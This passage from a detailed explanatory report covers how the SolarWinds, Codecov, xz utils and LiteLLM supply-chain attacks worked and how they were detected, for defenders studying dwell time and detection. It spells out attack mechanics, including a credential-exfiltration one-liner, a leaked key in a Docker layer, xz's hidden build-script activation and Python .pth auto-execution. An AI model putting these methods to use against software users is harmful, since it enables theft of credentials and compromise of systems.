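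FireEye also ran Orion and had installed the compromised update. Its own specialists noticed nothing for several months, partly because the attackers were rarely active. In Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for ‘several months’ in FireEye’s network*, Mandia describes them as active for three hours one day, then absent for a week before returning for a couple of hours.

The attackers also stopped depending on the backdoor. In Mandia's account, SUNBURST first gave them a way into thousands of networks. They then entered the few that interested them, stole passwords and other credentials, and from then on signed in as employees. FireEye's analysts found that the attackers routinely removed their backdoors once they could log in this way. This would have left less malicious software for an investigator to find, but the attackers now had to use the victim's login system, which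 kept records.

FireEye's staff needed a password and a code sent to their phone to connect remotely. In November 2020 the system produced an alert because someone had registered a second phone to receive codes for an employee's account. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, told two House committees that such registrations are common when a popular new phone comes out. The company followed up anyway and found that the employee had not registered the phone. In *Sun Stroke*, a talk about the case, Zetter credits a Mandiant analyst for investigating a routine alert that many others would have ignored.

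Zetter reported in Wired that the alert came on 10 November, whereas Mandia said in his statement that FireEye first identified an intrusion in late November. The two dates may refer to different points in the investigation. Going by the earlier date, FireEye found the malicious file 32 days after the alert.

An account alert like this is easier to resolve than odd traffic, because asking the employee whether the phone was theirs could settle whether there was an intruder. The Justice Department had no one comparable to ask about its Orion server. Only SolarWinds could say which addresses Orion ought to contact, and SolarWinds did not know what was in its own product. But the phone had no visible connection with Orion, so it proved that someone had got in without showing how.

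### From one server to one file

FireEye put about 100 people on the investigation. On 8 December it announced that a state-sponsored group had broken in and stolen some of the tools FireEye used to test its customers' security. It still didn't know how the group had got in.

The investigators searched the company's thousands of computers for the earliest trace of the attackers and found it on a SolarWinds server. Mandia recalled in the KTTZ interview that they could find nothing bad on that machine and suspected it only because it held the earliest evidence. The Justice Department and Volexity had also traced suspicious activity to an Orion server, but FireEye, unlike them, then stopped assuming that the vendor's software was sound.

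FireEye took apart the whole Orion update, which contained about 18,000 files. Mandia told the Senate that 3,500 of them were executable, meaning that a computer could run them as programs; in the interview he put the number at over 4,000. His analysts converted these into more than a million lines of assembly code, a low-level notation for a program's instructions to the processor that few people can read well. They found the backdoor in one file, the BusinessLayer component.

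Few organisations could have repeated this search. FireEye took Orion apart only after thousands of hours of other forensic work, according to remarks by Mandia that The Record quoted. It could justify the search because it already knew it had an intruder and had excluded the other ways in. The Justice Department's investigators had much less reason to examine 18,000 files, since they had one odd server and a vendor that had found no problem.

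Two senators wondered at the hearing whether the operation would still have been running if FireEye had not found it. Nobody can know, although reports were starting to accumulate at SolarWinds by November and another victim might have pressed harder. But the attackers had already stopped adding SUNBURST to new builds and were replacing it with ordinary logins on the networks they cared about, so the evidence linking the break-ins to Orion was disappearing.

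FireEye notified SolarWinds on 12 December and published its analysis the next day, including technical signs that other organisations could look for in their own networks. It had found that certain replies to SUNBURST's lookups would make the backdoor shut itself down. Unit 42 reports that on 15 December Microsoft and other companies took control of the attackers' domain and began sending such replies. This disabled the copies of SUNBURST that were still making lookups, but did not remove the attackers from networks where they already had another way in.

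## Codecov (2021): a checksum that did not match

In early 2021 an attacker altered a script belonging to Codecov, a company that measures how thoroughly programmers test their code, after Codecov had published the checksum of the clean version. For two months the altered script copied passwords and keys from customers' build systems. Then one customer found that the script's checksum did not match the published one and told Codecov, which removed the malicious code the same day. Comparing checksums would not have exposed event-stream or SolarWinds, because in both cases the software was already malicious when its publisher released it.

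### A script that ran beside credentials

Many programming teams use a continuous integration (CI) service, which builds and tests a program automatically whenever someone changes it. Code coverage is the share of the program's lines that the tests run. Codecov's *Bash Uploader Security Update* (2021) explains that the Bash Uploader identified the CI service it was running on, collected the coverage reports and sent them to Codecov.

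This job needed little access, but the uploader ran in the same environment as programs that needed a lot. A CI run may download private code, publish a package or install a new version on the company's servers, and each step requires a credential. Teams often supply these credentials as environment variables, named values that any program in the run can read. *Codecov Discloses Supply Chain Compromise* (Barnard and Condon, 2021) lists cloud access keys, passwords and authentication tokens among the things the altered script could have taken.

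Customers usually ran the uploader with a single line in their CI settings. The line downloaded the current script from Codecov's website and passed it straight to Bash, the program that runs it. Any change to the script, whether made by Codecov or the attacker, therefore reached these customers at their next run. The line also saved no copy of the script to examine later. According to SecurityWeek's *Codecov Bash Uploader Dev Tool Compromised in Supply Chain Hack*, Codecov claimed more than 29,000 enterprises as users but did not say how many the attack affected.

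### How the attacker changed the script

The attacker got in through a different product, a version of Codecov's service that customers could run on their own machines. Codecov distributed it as a public Docker image, a package containing a program and everything it needs to run. Docker builds an image in layers. If a developer copies in a secret key and deletes it in a later step, the key disappears from the finished system but remains in the earlier layer, where anyone who downloads the image can find it. Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021) says the attacker extracted a key for Codecov's Google cloud storage from such a layer. The key allowed the attacker to overwrite the Bash Uploader, which was in that storage.

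The attacker added one line, which worked as follows:

1. `git remote -v` listed the addresses of the project's code repository.
2. `env` listed every environment variable, including any credentials.
3. `curl` sent both lists to the attacker's server. The setting `-sm 0.5` made it work silently and give up after half a second.
4. `|| true` let the build continue normally if the transfer failed.

These settings removed most of the side effects that might have exposed the theft. The line printed no warning, could not crash the build, and added at most half a second to a process that often takes minutes. It still connected to an unfamiliar address, as SUNBURST had. But the uploader was built to send data over the internet, and CI machines often last for only one run, so few customers would have had a record of normal traffic to compare the connection with.

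The script contained the malicious line only some of the time. Codecov counted 108 separate periods between 31 January and 1 April 2021 in which customers could download the altered version, nearly two a day on average. It has not explained the gaps. The attacker may have restored the clean version to avoid notice, or Codecov's own frequent updates may have overwritten the altered copy until the attacker put it back. A customer who checked the script during a gap would have found nothing wrong, but could still have downloaded the malicious version on the next run.

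### The comparison

Codecov published several checksums for each version of the script, including one computed with SHA-256. This method turns a file of any size into a number that people usually write as 64 letters and digits. A small change to the file produces a completely different value, as two files of one word each show:

| Contents of the file, with no line break | First 16 characters of the SHA-256 value |
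|---|---|
| hello | 2cf24dba5fb0a30e |
| Hello | 185f8db32271fe25 |

The checksum has 2^256 possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same checksum as a given one. An attacker therefore cannot add a malicious line and then adjust the rest of the script until it matches the old checksum.

Suppose a developer offers a file containing "hello" for download and publishes its checksum, which begins 2cf2, on a different site. An attacker replaces the file with one containing "Hello". A user who downloads it computes a checksum beginning 185f, sees that it differs from the published one, and knows that this is not the file the developer described. If the developer had put the checksum on the download page and the attacker could edit that page, the attacker would have replaced the checksum too, and the user would have seen a match despite having the wrong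 file.

This happened to Linux Mint, a free operating system, in February 2016. *Trouble at Linux Mint* (Corbet, 2016) describes how attackers broke into the project's website through a flaw in its publishing software and changed the download page to offer a version with a backdoor. They also changed the checksum on the site so that the bad file would pass, according to gHacks' *Linux Mint hacked, ISO images compromised*. Lee, in *Backdoored Linux Mint, and the Perils of Checksums*, points out that no choice of checksum method solves this problem.

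Codecov's arrangement was safer because the script that customers downloaded was in Google's storage, while its checksums were on GitHub with the source code. The attacker's key gave access to the storage but not the GitHub account. On the morning of 1 April, a customer whom Codecov has not named computed the SHA-256 value of the script that Codecov's website was serving, found that it differed from the value on GitHub, and reported the difference by email.

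| Date in 2021 | Event | Days since first alteration |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | The attacker first alters the script | 0 |
| 1 April | A customer reports the mismatch, and Codecov removes the malicious line | 60 |
| 15 April | Codecov tells its customers and the public | 74 |
| 29 April | Codecov publishes the attacker's server addresses and tells affected customers which variables may have leaked | 88 |

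CISA's *Codecov Releases New Detections for Supply Chain Compromise* gives the same dates. The dwell time was 60 days, compared with 46 for event-stream and about 260 for SolarWinds. Unlike in those two cases, almost none of it came after the first anomaly, because a checksum mismatch identifies the file that has changed. Codecov also had the clean script on GitHub, so it could compare the two versions and see the added line.

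Removing the line stopped further theft, but the stolen credentials would keep working until their owners replaced them, and Codecov waited 14 days to notify them. It said it needed the time to investigate and give accurate information. A short early notice telling customers to replace their credentials would have required much less investigation than a full account.

### A check that few people made

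Customers could have made the same comparison on 31 January. Codecov said afterwards that the uploader had always had a way to validate checksums, but that it "did not fully or properly document" how to use it. In a later post, Codecov added that the method was "not as visible as it could be" and that some of its own ready-made integrations with other companies' CI services did not use it. Customers who used those integrations had left the download to Codecov and might reasonably have assumed that Codecov was checking it.

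The documentation also contained a mistake in the command for computing the checksum. On 20 April, five days after the disclosure, a programmer called Pure.Krome asked on a help forum why the command didn't work (*trying to add a this checksum check to my shell script*, 2021). A Codecov employee, Tom Hu, confirmed that it was wrong. It sent the downloaded script to the checksum program but also named a file for the program to read, "codecov", which a customer following the instructions would not have had. The corrected command only printed a checksum. The customer still had to find the published value, compare the two and then run the script. Pure.Krome gave up and asked for a complete example.

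Hu (2021), in *Validating the Bash Script on CI*, provided one on 5 May, more than a month after the discovery. The customer's CI system now had to:

1. download the script and save it instead of running it immediately;
2. read the version number inside the script;
3. fetch the published checksums for that version from GitHub;
4. compute the checksums of the saved script and compare them;
5. run the saved copy.

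Taking the version number from a script that an attacker may have altered does not weaken the check, because a false number could only direct the customer to the checksums of another genuine version, and the altered script would not match those either. The last step is easier to get wrong. In the similar instructions that Codecov published with the uploader's source code, the command to run the script simply follows the comparison. A CI system that stops at the first error would not run an altered script, but an ordinary command line would report the mismatch and then run the script anyway.

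All this replaced a single line that already worked, and it had no visible benefit unless an attack was under way. Even security-conscious projects had not done it. Two weeks after the disclosure, Stinner (2021) reported in *Code coverage on the CI* that the project behind the Python programming language was still running Codecov's script without validating it.

Not everyone has to check, though, because one customer who reports a mismatch can protect all the others. If customers check one in 10,000 downloads at random, the chance that 10,000 malicious downloads all escape a check is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. For 50,000 downloads, it is less than 1%. Codecov has not published the number of malicious downloads, but for such a popular tool, going 60 days without detection suggests that checks were extremely rare or that some customers checked only during the gaps.

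Codecov was better placed to check the script than any customer because it knew what the script should contain. A small program that downloaded the public copy every few minutes and compared it with the version on GitHub would probably have found the change on the first day.

### What a match can establish

The comparison worked because the attacker changed the script after Codecov had computed its checksum. Codecov's developers could use a tool that automatically recalculated the checksums whenever they changed the script. If the attacker had added the malicious line to the source code on GitHub, the tool could have given the malicious version a matching checksum, much as SolarWinds gave the tampered Orion file a valid signature.

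A mismatch doesn't prove an attack either. Codecov added automatic checksum verification to its GitHub integration in version 1.4.0, according to Codecov's *Releases*, and by 20 April it had produced a false alarm. Lightrun's *Action failed* (2021), a copy of the problem report, shows two identical checksums for the script. The comparison seems to have failed because the published list also contained a checksum for another file. The build stopped with a message telling the user to contact Codecov's security team immediately. Three months later, a customer found two checksums that did differ, according to Lightrun's *Codecov uploader shasum does not match uploader hash* (2021). A Codecov employee attributed this to a timing problem while the company was releasing a new version. Frequent false alarms could teach users to ignore a real one.

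### Alerts and signatures

Codecov replaced its keys, rebuilt its public Docker images without the earlier layers, and set up alerts to tell staff of any change to the script in storage. The alerts matter most for reducing dwell time because they do not depend on a customer noticing the change. Codecov also made its integrations verify checksums and replaced the Bash Uploader with a new program, shutting down the old one in February 2022.

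Codecov signs the file that contains the new program's checksum, and users verify the signature before they compare checksums. Codecov now keeps the program, checksum and signature on the same server, because an attacker who replaced all three would still lack the secret key needed to make a valid signature.

A signature protects users only if the signing key stays secret. HashiCorp, another victim of the attack, makes tools for running cloud systems. It signed the checksums of its products with a key that it supplied to some of its CI runs as an environment variable. HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2021-12* (2021) reports that the altered Codecov script had exposed this key. Anyone who held it could have signed checksums for a malicious version of HashiCorp's software, and even customers who verified the signature would have accepted them. HashiCorp found no evidence that anyone had done so. It revoked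 the key, checked its existing releases and signed them again with a new key.

Cybersecurity Dive reported that Ronen Slavin of the security company Cycode objected to Codecov's new uploader because users were still responsible for verifying it. That remains true for people who download the program by hand. Codecov's instructions strongly recommend the checks but call them optional. Its integrations for GitHub, CircleCI and Bitrise now run the checks automatically.

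The best evidence that these automatic checks are widely used comes from their failures. In April 2026 Codecov republished some releases while its servers still held older copies, and the integrity check blocked uploads for about 20 minutes, according to Pingoru's *Integrity verification on the CLI/Action is failing and blocking uploads to Codecov* (2026). On 6 June 2026 Codecov's public key disappeared from the site the integrations fetched it from, and uploads failed widely, according to Pingoru's *Codecov uploaders (Action/Orb/Step) fail gpg verification* (2026). Codecov deleted the old account and published the same key under a new name. An attacker might also announce a new account to get users to trust a false key, so Codecov told users how to confirm that the key was the old one.

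## xz utils (2024): half a second of extra login time

xz utils is a set of free programs for compressing files, and almost every Linux system includes it. In February 2024 one of its two maintainers released a version with a backdoor into sshd, the program that accepts remote logins on a Linux machine. Whoever held the right secret key could have run commands on an affected machine without logging in. Andres Freund, a database developer, exposed the backdoor five weeks later. In the popular version of the story, he noticed that his logins were taking half a second too long. The delay was real, but he measured it only after two other oddities had made him suspicious.

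### Two years of ordinary work

The attacker used the name Jia Tan and may have been several people. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), Jia Tan sent a harmless first patch to the project's mailing list on 29 October 2021. xz had a single unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin. In the spring of 2022, strangers began complaining on the list that he worked too slowly, and one told him that nothing would progress until the project had a new maintainer. Collin answered that he had long-term mental health problems and that xz was a hobby. The strangers have left almost no other trace online, and the timeline concludes that the attacker probably invented them to push Collin into sharing control. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly.

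| Date | Event | Days from the release of 5.6.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2021 | Jia Tan sends a first patch | −848 |
| 30 December 2022 | Earliest evidence that Jia Tan can change the code directly | −421 |
| 24 February 2024 | Jia Tan releases version 5.6.0 with the backdoor | 0 |
| About 27 February | First anomaly: Freund's automated tests report memory errors | 3 |
| 4 March | Red Hat investigates memory errors in the same library | 9 |
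| 9 March | Jia Tan releases version 5.6.1 | 14 |
| 28 March | Identification: Freund alerts Linux distributors privately, and Debian withdraws the new version | 33 |
| 29 March | Freund tells the public | 34 |

*Wolves in the Repository* (2025), a study of the project's development history, also dates 5.6.0 to 24 February but puts the first malicious change to the repository on 22 January, a month earlier than the timeline does. The dwell time, counted from release, was 33 days (34 to the public warning), the shortest of the four cases. Jia Tan had spent about 25 times that long gaining trust, whereas the event-stream attacker went from first email to malicious release in about five weeks.

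Because of the long preparation, anyone who checked up on Jia Tan in 2023 would have found a helpful and productive contributor. *Wolves in the Repository* found malicious code in only eight of the project's commits (recorded changes), while most of the activity looked like normal open-source work.

### What Freund noticed

Freund worked at Microsoft on PostgreSQL, a widely used database. He was testing a change with a very small effect on speed, so he first made his machine as idle as he could. But sshd kept using the processor in short bursts. Internet scanners constantly try to log in to any machine they can reach, and their attempts were failing immediately because the usernames they guessed did not exist. Rejecting an unknown user should take very little processing, and the attempts were no more frequent than usual.

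He ran a profiler, a tool that samples a running program many times a second to estimate how much time it spends in each function. sshd was spending much of its time in liblzma, xz's compression library, and in code the profiler could not match to a function name.

Both findings were strange. Rejecting a login doesn't involve compressing anything, and the version of sshd that its developers publish doesn't use liblzma. Debian and several other Linux distributions had modified sshd to tell systemd, the program that manages background services, when it had finished starting. The library they used to send this message loaded liblzma. The missing names were strange because Freund had installed the files that supply them. He considered innocent explanations, such as having forgotten one of those files, but none held up.

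He then remembered that a few weeks earlier, after some package updates, his automated PostgreSQL tests had begun to fail under valgrind, a tool that checks a running program for memory errors. In an interview for The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Behind the Scenes of the XZ vuln* (2024), he dated the first failures to about 27 February. He had looked into them at the time but couldn't work out xz's obscure build scripts, so he suppressed the warning and hoped that the next version would fix it.

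Freund has denied the popular story that a login delay started his investigation. On the day he published his findings, he posted as andresfreund in *A backdoor in xz* (2024), a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, that he "didn't even notice it during logging in". In the podcast, he agreed that the story was a myth. A guest on SE Radio, a programming podcast, still told listeners that Freund investigated because he had found logins taking half a second longer than usual.

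### What the half second was for

Freund (2024) reported the measurement to a public security mailing list in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*. He timed an attempt to log in as a nonexistent user, which took 0.299 seconds without the backdoor and 0.807 seconds with it. The program making the attempt used 0.202 seconds of processor time in both cases, so the extra half second came from sshd, the server program handling the login.

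The backdoor had to replace one of the functions that sshd uses to check a user's key, so it first had to find where various functions were in memory. It did this while sshd was starting by reading through symbol tables, which list the functions in programs and libraries by name and location. This search was slow and caused the delay. sshd starts a fresh copy of itself for each incoming connection, so every attempt by every scanner set off the search again.

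The delay helped Freund work out what the code did. The backdoor ran only under certain conditions, apparently to make it harder to analyse. It tried to detect some debugging tools, and the slowdown disappeared when he started sshd by hand. Freund could test for it without a debugger or even a login, because sshd took about 0.5 seconds to print its help text when the backdoor was active and 0.01 seconds when it was not. He could change one setting, run the command again and tell from the time whether the backdoor was still active.

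Freund found more evidence when he rebuilt xz. The build produced the same intermediate file more than once with different contents, and one version was about 50 kilobytes larger than before. He still assumed that someone had tampered with Debian's package, because the code in xz's public repository didn't reproduce the problem. He discovered that the tampering had happened in the xz project itself only when he obtained the release files it distributed.

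### Why processor time rarely gives a payload away

Half a second per connection is a long time for such a small task, but it is hard to see in a machine's total workload. Freund's workstation had 20 processor cores. If scanners had made 120 attempts an hour, the backdoor would have used about one minute of the 1,200 minutes of processor time available, or less than 0.1%. An administrator would not have seen this on a graph of average load, and noticing the bursts of activity required knowing that the machine should be idle.

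Extra running time can reveal a payload only if the payload adds work, and altered model weights don't have to add any. The payload also has to repeat that work often enough for someone to notice. If the xz backdoor had searched the symbol tables only once, when the machine was switched on, the half-second delay would have been lost among everything else that happens at startup.

Freund called the discovery the result of "a lot of coincidences". The circumstances he has described include these:

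- He needed an unusually quiet machine. With a web browser open, he thought, the bursts might have gone unnoticed.
- He had turned off the feature that briefly speeds up the processor, to make his measurements more consistent, and this made each burst last longer.
- His server-class processor had slower individual cores than a modern laptop, which had the same effect.
- Scanners happened to be trying to log in while he was watching.
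- He had already seen the valgrind errors, in an unrelated project.
- He had worked on databases, libraries and the core of the operating system, and so had some idea of how the pieces fitted together.

Freund also suspects that the attackers were in a hurry. Developers of systemd had been discussing how to make its library load fewer others, and on 29 February one of them proposed a change that would have stopped it loading liblzma, which would have cut the connection between xz and sshd. He guesses that the attackers expected this change and released the backdoor before they had made it fast. Nobody outside the operation can confirm this, though the memory errors suggest that the attackers had not tested the code thoroughly.

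Neither oddity would probably have been enough on its own. Memory errors in a new version of a library usually come from a programming mistake, much as event-stream's warning looked like outdated code in nodemon. A busy sshd can result from its settings or from heavy scanning. Freund had investigated the memory errors in February and given up, and he doubts that he would have solved the second puzzle without remembering the first. By late March he had two unrelated tests pointing to the same recently updated library, and one of them showed it running in a program that had no use for it. An ordinary bug in a compression library would not easily explain both results.

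### A bug report that reached the attacker

Other people had part of this evidence. On 4 March, engineers at Red Hat, which sponsors the Fedora distribution, were discussing a report of memory errors, *Invalid writes regression in liblzma.so* (Red Hat Bugzilla, 2024). One of them, Richard Jones, could not reproduce the errors in xz's own tests but ran into them in one of his own projects. The trace led to the function `_get_cpuid`, where the backdoor began. Jones (2024) told Fedora's developers that the cause was still unclear and asked anyone who encountered the fault to send a more complete trace.

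Fedora also reported the bug to the maintainer, Jia Tan, as distributions normally do. Jia Tan had been emailing Jones to press for the new version, and had prepared for such reports. Mail to the project's bug address went to both maintainers, and in March 2023 Jia Tan had changed the settings of Google's free testing service for open-source software so that its reports on xz would go to that address too.

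The fix took five days. On 8 March Jia Tan committed a change described as a fix for the valgrind errors, which the timeline calls a misdirection. On 9 March Jia Tan actually fixed them by replacing the two files that contained the backdoor, saying that the originals had used random data and that the new ones would be easier to reproduce. Version 5.6.1 came out the same day. According to Freund, the errors had occurred because some systems arranged a program's working memory differently from the layout the backdoor was built for. The new version also removed function names from the hidden code, but it kept the slow search, which nobody had complained about.

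So the attackers were watching for signs that could expose them and removing those signs as they appeared. If Freund had first run his tests in mid-March, they might have shown nothing, leaving sshd's high CPU use as his only clue.

Fedora had meanwhile disabled the backdoor without knowing it existed. To work around the memory errors temporarily, Jones turned off a feature that lets a library choose between versions of a function as it loads. The backdoor needed this feature, and Jones later explained that the malicious build script skipped its work when the feature was off.

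### How far the versions spread

Linux distributions release new software in stages, which limited the harm. Debian added 5.6.0 to its unstable branch on 26 February and to its testing branch on 5 March, but the compromised versions had not reached its stable release. Fedora shipped them in its development branch and in the beta of Fedora 40, and openSUSE distributed them too. Red Hat judged that the attack had affected a very limited set of systems worldwide. On 28 March, as Freund was alerting the distributors, Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to adopt 5.6.1.

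Withdrawing the versions did not remove every copy. In August 2025 the security company Binarly reported in *Persistent Risk* (2025) that it had found the backdoor in more than 35 Docker images on the public store Docker Hub, including 12 from Debian and others built on top of those. It had checked only a small part of the site. Binarly asked Debian to take its images down, but the maintainers left them up, saying users should be running current ones. The practical risk is small, since an attacker would need both the secret key and network access to a container running sshd.

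### The archive and the repository

The backdoor could also have been found without running it. Open-source projects keep their code in a public repository, where anyone can see each change and who made it. Many also publish each release as a single compressed file of source code, called a release archive or "tarball", and distributions often build from that. The attackers put most of the backdoor in the repository, disguised as compressed files for testing xz, but the part that unpacked and activated it was only in the release archives. Tukaani's *xz backdoor* (2024), a statement on the project's own site, confirms this and that Jia Tan made and signed the archives for 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. As with SolarWinds, the archives would have passed a signature check.

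Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the activating code, as it did the extra code in flatmap-stream, but it would also have revealed many legitimate differences. Maintainers routinely add files to an archive that are not in the repository, mostly long scripts that a tool generates to prepare the build on different kinds of computer. Otto Kekäläinen, a Debian developer, lists the differences for a later, clean version of xz in Optimized by Otto's *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*. One generated script has 26,434 lines. The attackers added a few dozen lines in a file called `build-to-host.m4`, which such archives normally contain. Kekäläinen could identify only one visible slip, a version number of 30 in the first line where the genuine file had 3.

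Few people made the comparison. In March 2024, one developer wrote to a Debian mailing list that he usually did it when preparing a package and had assumed that other packagers had tools for it, but had now learned that not everyone did this. In *Security lessons from liblzma* (Momjian, 2024), a discussion among PostgreSQL's developers, Freund argued that packagers would probably have noticed the added code if xz's archives had normally matched its repository. The archives normally contained dozens of extra files, so one more attracted no attention. Another participant suggested deleting the generated scripts and regenerating them, but Freund pointed out that the tool that generates them would have used the altered file in the archive and recreated the attack.

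Vincent Bernat thought, in a Debian discussion on 1 April, that the attackers would have put everything in the repository if distributions had built from there. On LWN, mdeslaur went further and argued that the mismatch made the malicious code easy to spot, which was true once Freund knew where to look. But the attackers controlled the repository and still kept the activating code out of it, presumably because they expected more people to read a change there. If distributions had built from the repository, the attackers would have had to take that risk, though it might not have stopped them.

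### Whether better checks would have caught it

Kekäläinen concluded in an October 2025 audit that a careful packager following Debian's best practices could not reasonably have found the backdoor, and that without the slowdown it would probably have gone undetected for months or years. That conclusion applies to people reading code, and several other proposals would have machines do the comparison instead.

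One check relies on reproducible builds. A build is reproducible if running it twice on the same source code under the same conditions gives identical files, bit for bit. Many builds aren't reproducible, for instance because they record the time. Outsiders usually use reproducible builds to check that a published program came from its published source. In that form, the check would have missed the xz backdoor, because everyone who built from the compromised archive would have produced the same compromised library.

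Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, proposes a variation that does apply. It builds xz once from the release archive and once from a snapshot of the repository, then compares the resulting libraries instead of the source code. Harmless extra files do not affect the comparison because they do not change the built library. When Malka tried this on a clean version, the libraries were identical. With the backdoor active, the library from the repository was 210 kilobytes, while the one from the archive was 258 kilobytes and contained the added function `_get_cpuid`.

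At first, however, the two libraries came out the same. Malka works on NixOS, a distribution that had also shipped the compromised version, but the malicious script activated the backdoor only when it detected a build for a Debian-type or Fedora-type package. Malka had to imitate a Fedora build to make the libraries differ, and acknowledges that the method would not have found the backdoor in an ordinary NixOS build. Debian or Fedora could have found it this way in their own builds on the first day if they had already set up the double build and treated any difference as a reason to stop.

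A language model can also compare compiled files. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini on the compiled libraries from xz versions 5.4.7 and 5.6.0. Each model summarised what had changed and then judged whether the change was malicious. GPT-5 correctly judged it malicious, both from its own summaries and from GPT-5 mini's, while GPT-5 mini judged it benign from its own summaries. Both models were released long after researchers had published detailed analyses of the xz backdoor, so GPT-5 may have recognised the case. The result is therefore weak evidence that it would have caught the attack in February 2024.

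*Build Code is Still Code* (2026) focuses on prevention. It describes a sandbox that isolates the phases of a build from one another, and explains how this would have kept the hidden code out of the finished library without anyone having to recognise it as malicious.

*Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) presents Lily, a tool that tests programs by fuzzing, which means feeding them large numbers of automatically varied inputs. Lily raises an alarm if a new version makes an unusual combination of requests to the operating system that the old version did not make for the same input. In ten-minute trials it caught 83% of backdoored releases on average, with false alarms on 4.3% of safe ones. Kokkonis and colleagues conclude that Lily would probably have prevented three real attacks, on PHP, ProFTPD and vsFTPd. They do not include xz, which would have been much harder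 to detect. Its backdoor worked only inside sshd, so fuzzing the compression library alone would not have activated it, and its commands required a key that only the attackers had.

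## LiteLLM and axios (2026): found within hours

The four older compromises lasted between 33 and about 260 days. In March 2026 attackers published malicious versions of two popular packages, LiteLLM and axios, a week apart, and people outside the projects identified each compromise within about an hour. A developer found the LiteLLM compromise because it froze his laptop. Security companies seem to have found the axios one without anything crashing. The malicious versions of both packages remained available for at least another hour and a half.

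LiteLLM is a Python library for calling AI models from many companies through a single interface. Users download it from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the Python counterpart of npm. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the attackers obtained a publishing token through an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner. LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy to check the project's code.

### A payload that kept restarting itself

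The attackers uploaded two versions of LiteLLM on 24 March. Version 1.82.7 carried the payload in the gateway, a component that only some users run. Version 1.82.8 followed thirteen minutes later and also contained a small file called `litellm_init.pth`. Python reads `.pth` files whenever it starts and executes any line in them that begins with `import`. The payload could therefore run without anyone using LiteLLM, as long as the package was installed.

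The payload collected passwords, cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets, encrypted them and sent them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own. But the attackers had overlooked what would happen when the payload itself used Python:

1. Any Python program starts, and Python executes the line in `litellm_init.pth`.
2. That line starts a new Python process to decode and run the payload.
3. The new process reads `litellm_init.pth` as it starts, and so launches another payload process.
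4. The payload also starts a separate Python process to collect the credentials, and this one reads the file too.

Each round adds more processes than the last (1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on). If none of them finished, about 11,000 would be running after 18 rounds. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), the first public report, calls this a fork bomb, a program that multiplies until the machine runs out of resources, and describes it as a bug in the malware. A simple check for whether the payload was already running would probably have prevented it.

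Callum McMahon, an engineer at the AI company FutureSearch, installed version 1.82.8 unintentionally, through a code editor plug-in that depended on LiteLLM and fetched the new version six minutes after its upload. He saw about 11,000 Python processes, his laptop slowed drastically, and he forced it to shut down at 11:09 UTC. The shutdown interrupted the malware, which two minutes earlier had started to install a program that would have kept it on the machine. McMahon later found only an empty file from that program.

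| Time on 24 March (UTC) | Event | Minutes since first upload |
|---|---|---|
| 10:39 | Attackers upload version 1.82.7 | 0 |
| 10:52 | Attackers upload version 1.82.8 | 13 |
| 10:58 | McMahon's editor installs 1.82.8 | 19 |
| 11:09 | First anomaly: McMahon shuts down his overloaded laptop | 30 |
| 11:40 | Identification: McMahon and an AI assistant find the malicious file | 61 |
| 11:58 | McMahon confirms that PyPI is still serving the file and emails PyPI | 79 |
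| 12:02 | FutureSearch publishes a warning | 83 |
| 12:30 | FutureSearch adds that 1.82.7 is malicious too | 111 |
| 13:11 | PyPI quarantines LiteLLM, so nobody can install it | 152 |
| 16:00 | By now, LiteLLM and PyPI have deleted both versions | 321 |

The dwell time was 61 minutes from the first malicious upload, or 48 minutes for the version that gave itself away.

### When the quarantine began

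Published accounts differ on how long people could install the malicious versions of LiteLLM. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says about 40 minutes. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) says about three hours and puts the quarantine at about 13:38. PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes.

The 40-minute figure can't be right, because McMahon downloaded a fresh copy from PyPI 79 minutes after the first upload. PyPI's figure is the most credible, since PyPI imposed the quarantine and its timeline fits McMahon's log. PyPI received its first report 79 minutes after the upload. Counting from 10:39, that is 11:58, the same minute that McMahon's log records his email. PyPI's figure then puts the quarantine at 13:11. LiteLLM's advice also mentions 16:00, by which time LiteLLM and PyPI had finished deleting the packages.

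Anyone who relied on the 40-minute figure to check their records would have ignored everything installed after 11:19. LiteLLM also shared two scripts that by default searched build logs only up to 12:44, before the quarantine began. Its written advice was safer because it treated any new installation between 10:39 and 16:00 as possibly affected.

### An AI assistant's wrong diagnosis

McMahon investigated with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and published the conversation in FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026). When he asked what had happened to his laptop, Claude first said that the strange commands he had seen were "not malware". It said that programming tools often encode commands this way and that Claude Code itself had probably got stuck in a loop. It then suggested that an update to his code editor was to blame. It also recommended limiting the number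 of processes he could run, which could have suppressed the symptom without removing the malware.

But McMahon had photographed the list of processes before shutting down, and he typed out the first few characters of the encoded command. A search for that text in his installed packages led to `litellm_init.pth`. The misdiagnosis had lasted 27 minutes and might have lasted much longer if he had accepted either explanation. He later wrote that it took "healthy skepticism" to get Claude to look for malice.

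Once they had the file, Claude saved a lot of time. It decoded the payload without running it and found that LiteLLM's public code repository had no release matching either version. It also told McMahon to write to PyPI's security address, a suggestion Willison (2026) highlights in *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack*. By contrast, Jayden Seric had struggled to find a working way to report event-stream in 2018. McMahon was worried about blaming the wrong package, so he asked for one more check. Claude downloaded LiteLLM again inside an isolated container and found the same file. McMahon sent the emails himself, and Claude drafted the public warning, which was online within three minutes.

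FutureSearch counts 72 minutes from the first symptom to public disclosure, but that interval starts with the upload of version 1.82.8. Disclosure came less than an hour after the forced shutdown. McMahon argues that developers without training in security research can now raise the alarm much faster. His case supports this, but only for the work that followed the correct diagnosis.

### Burying the report

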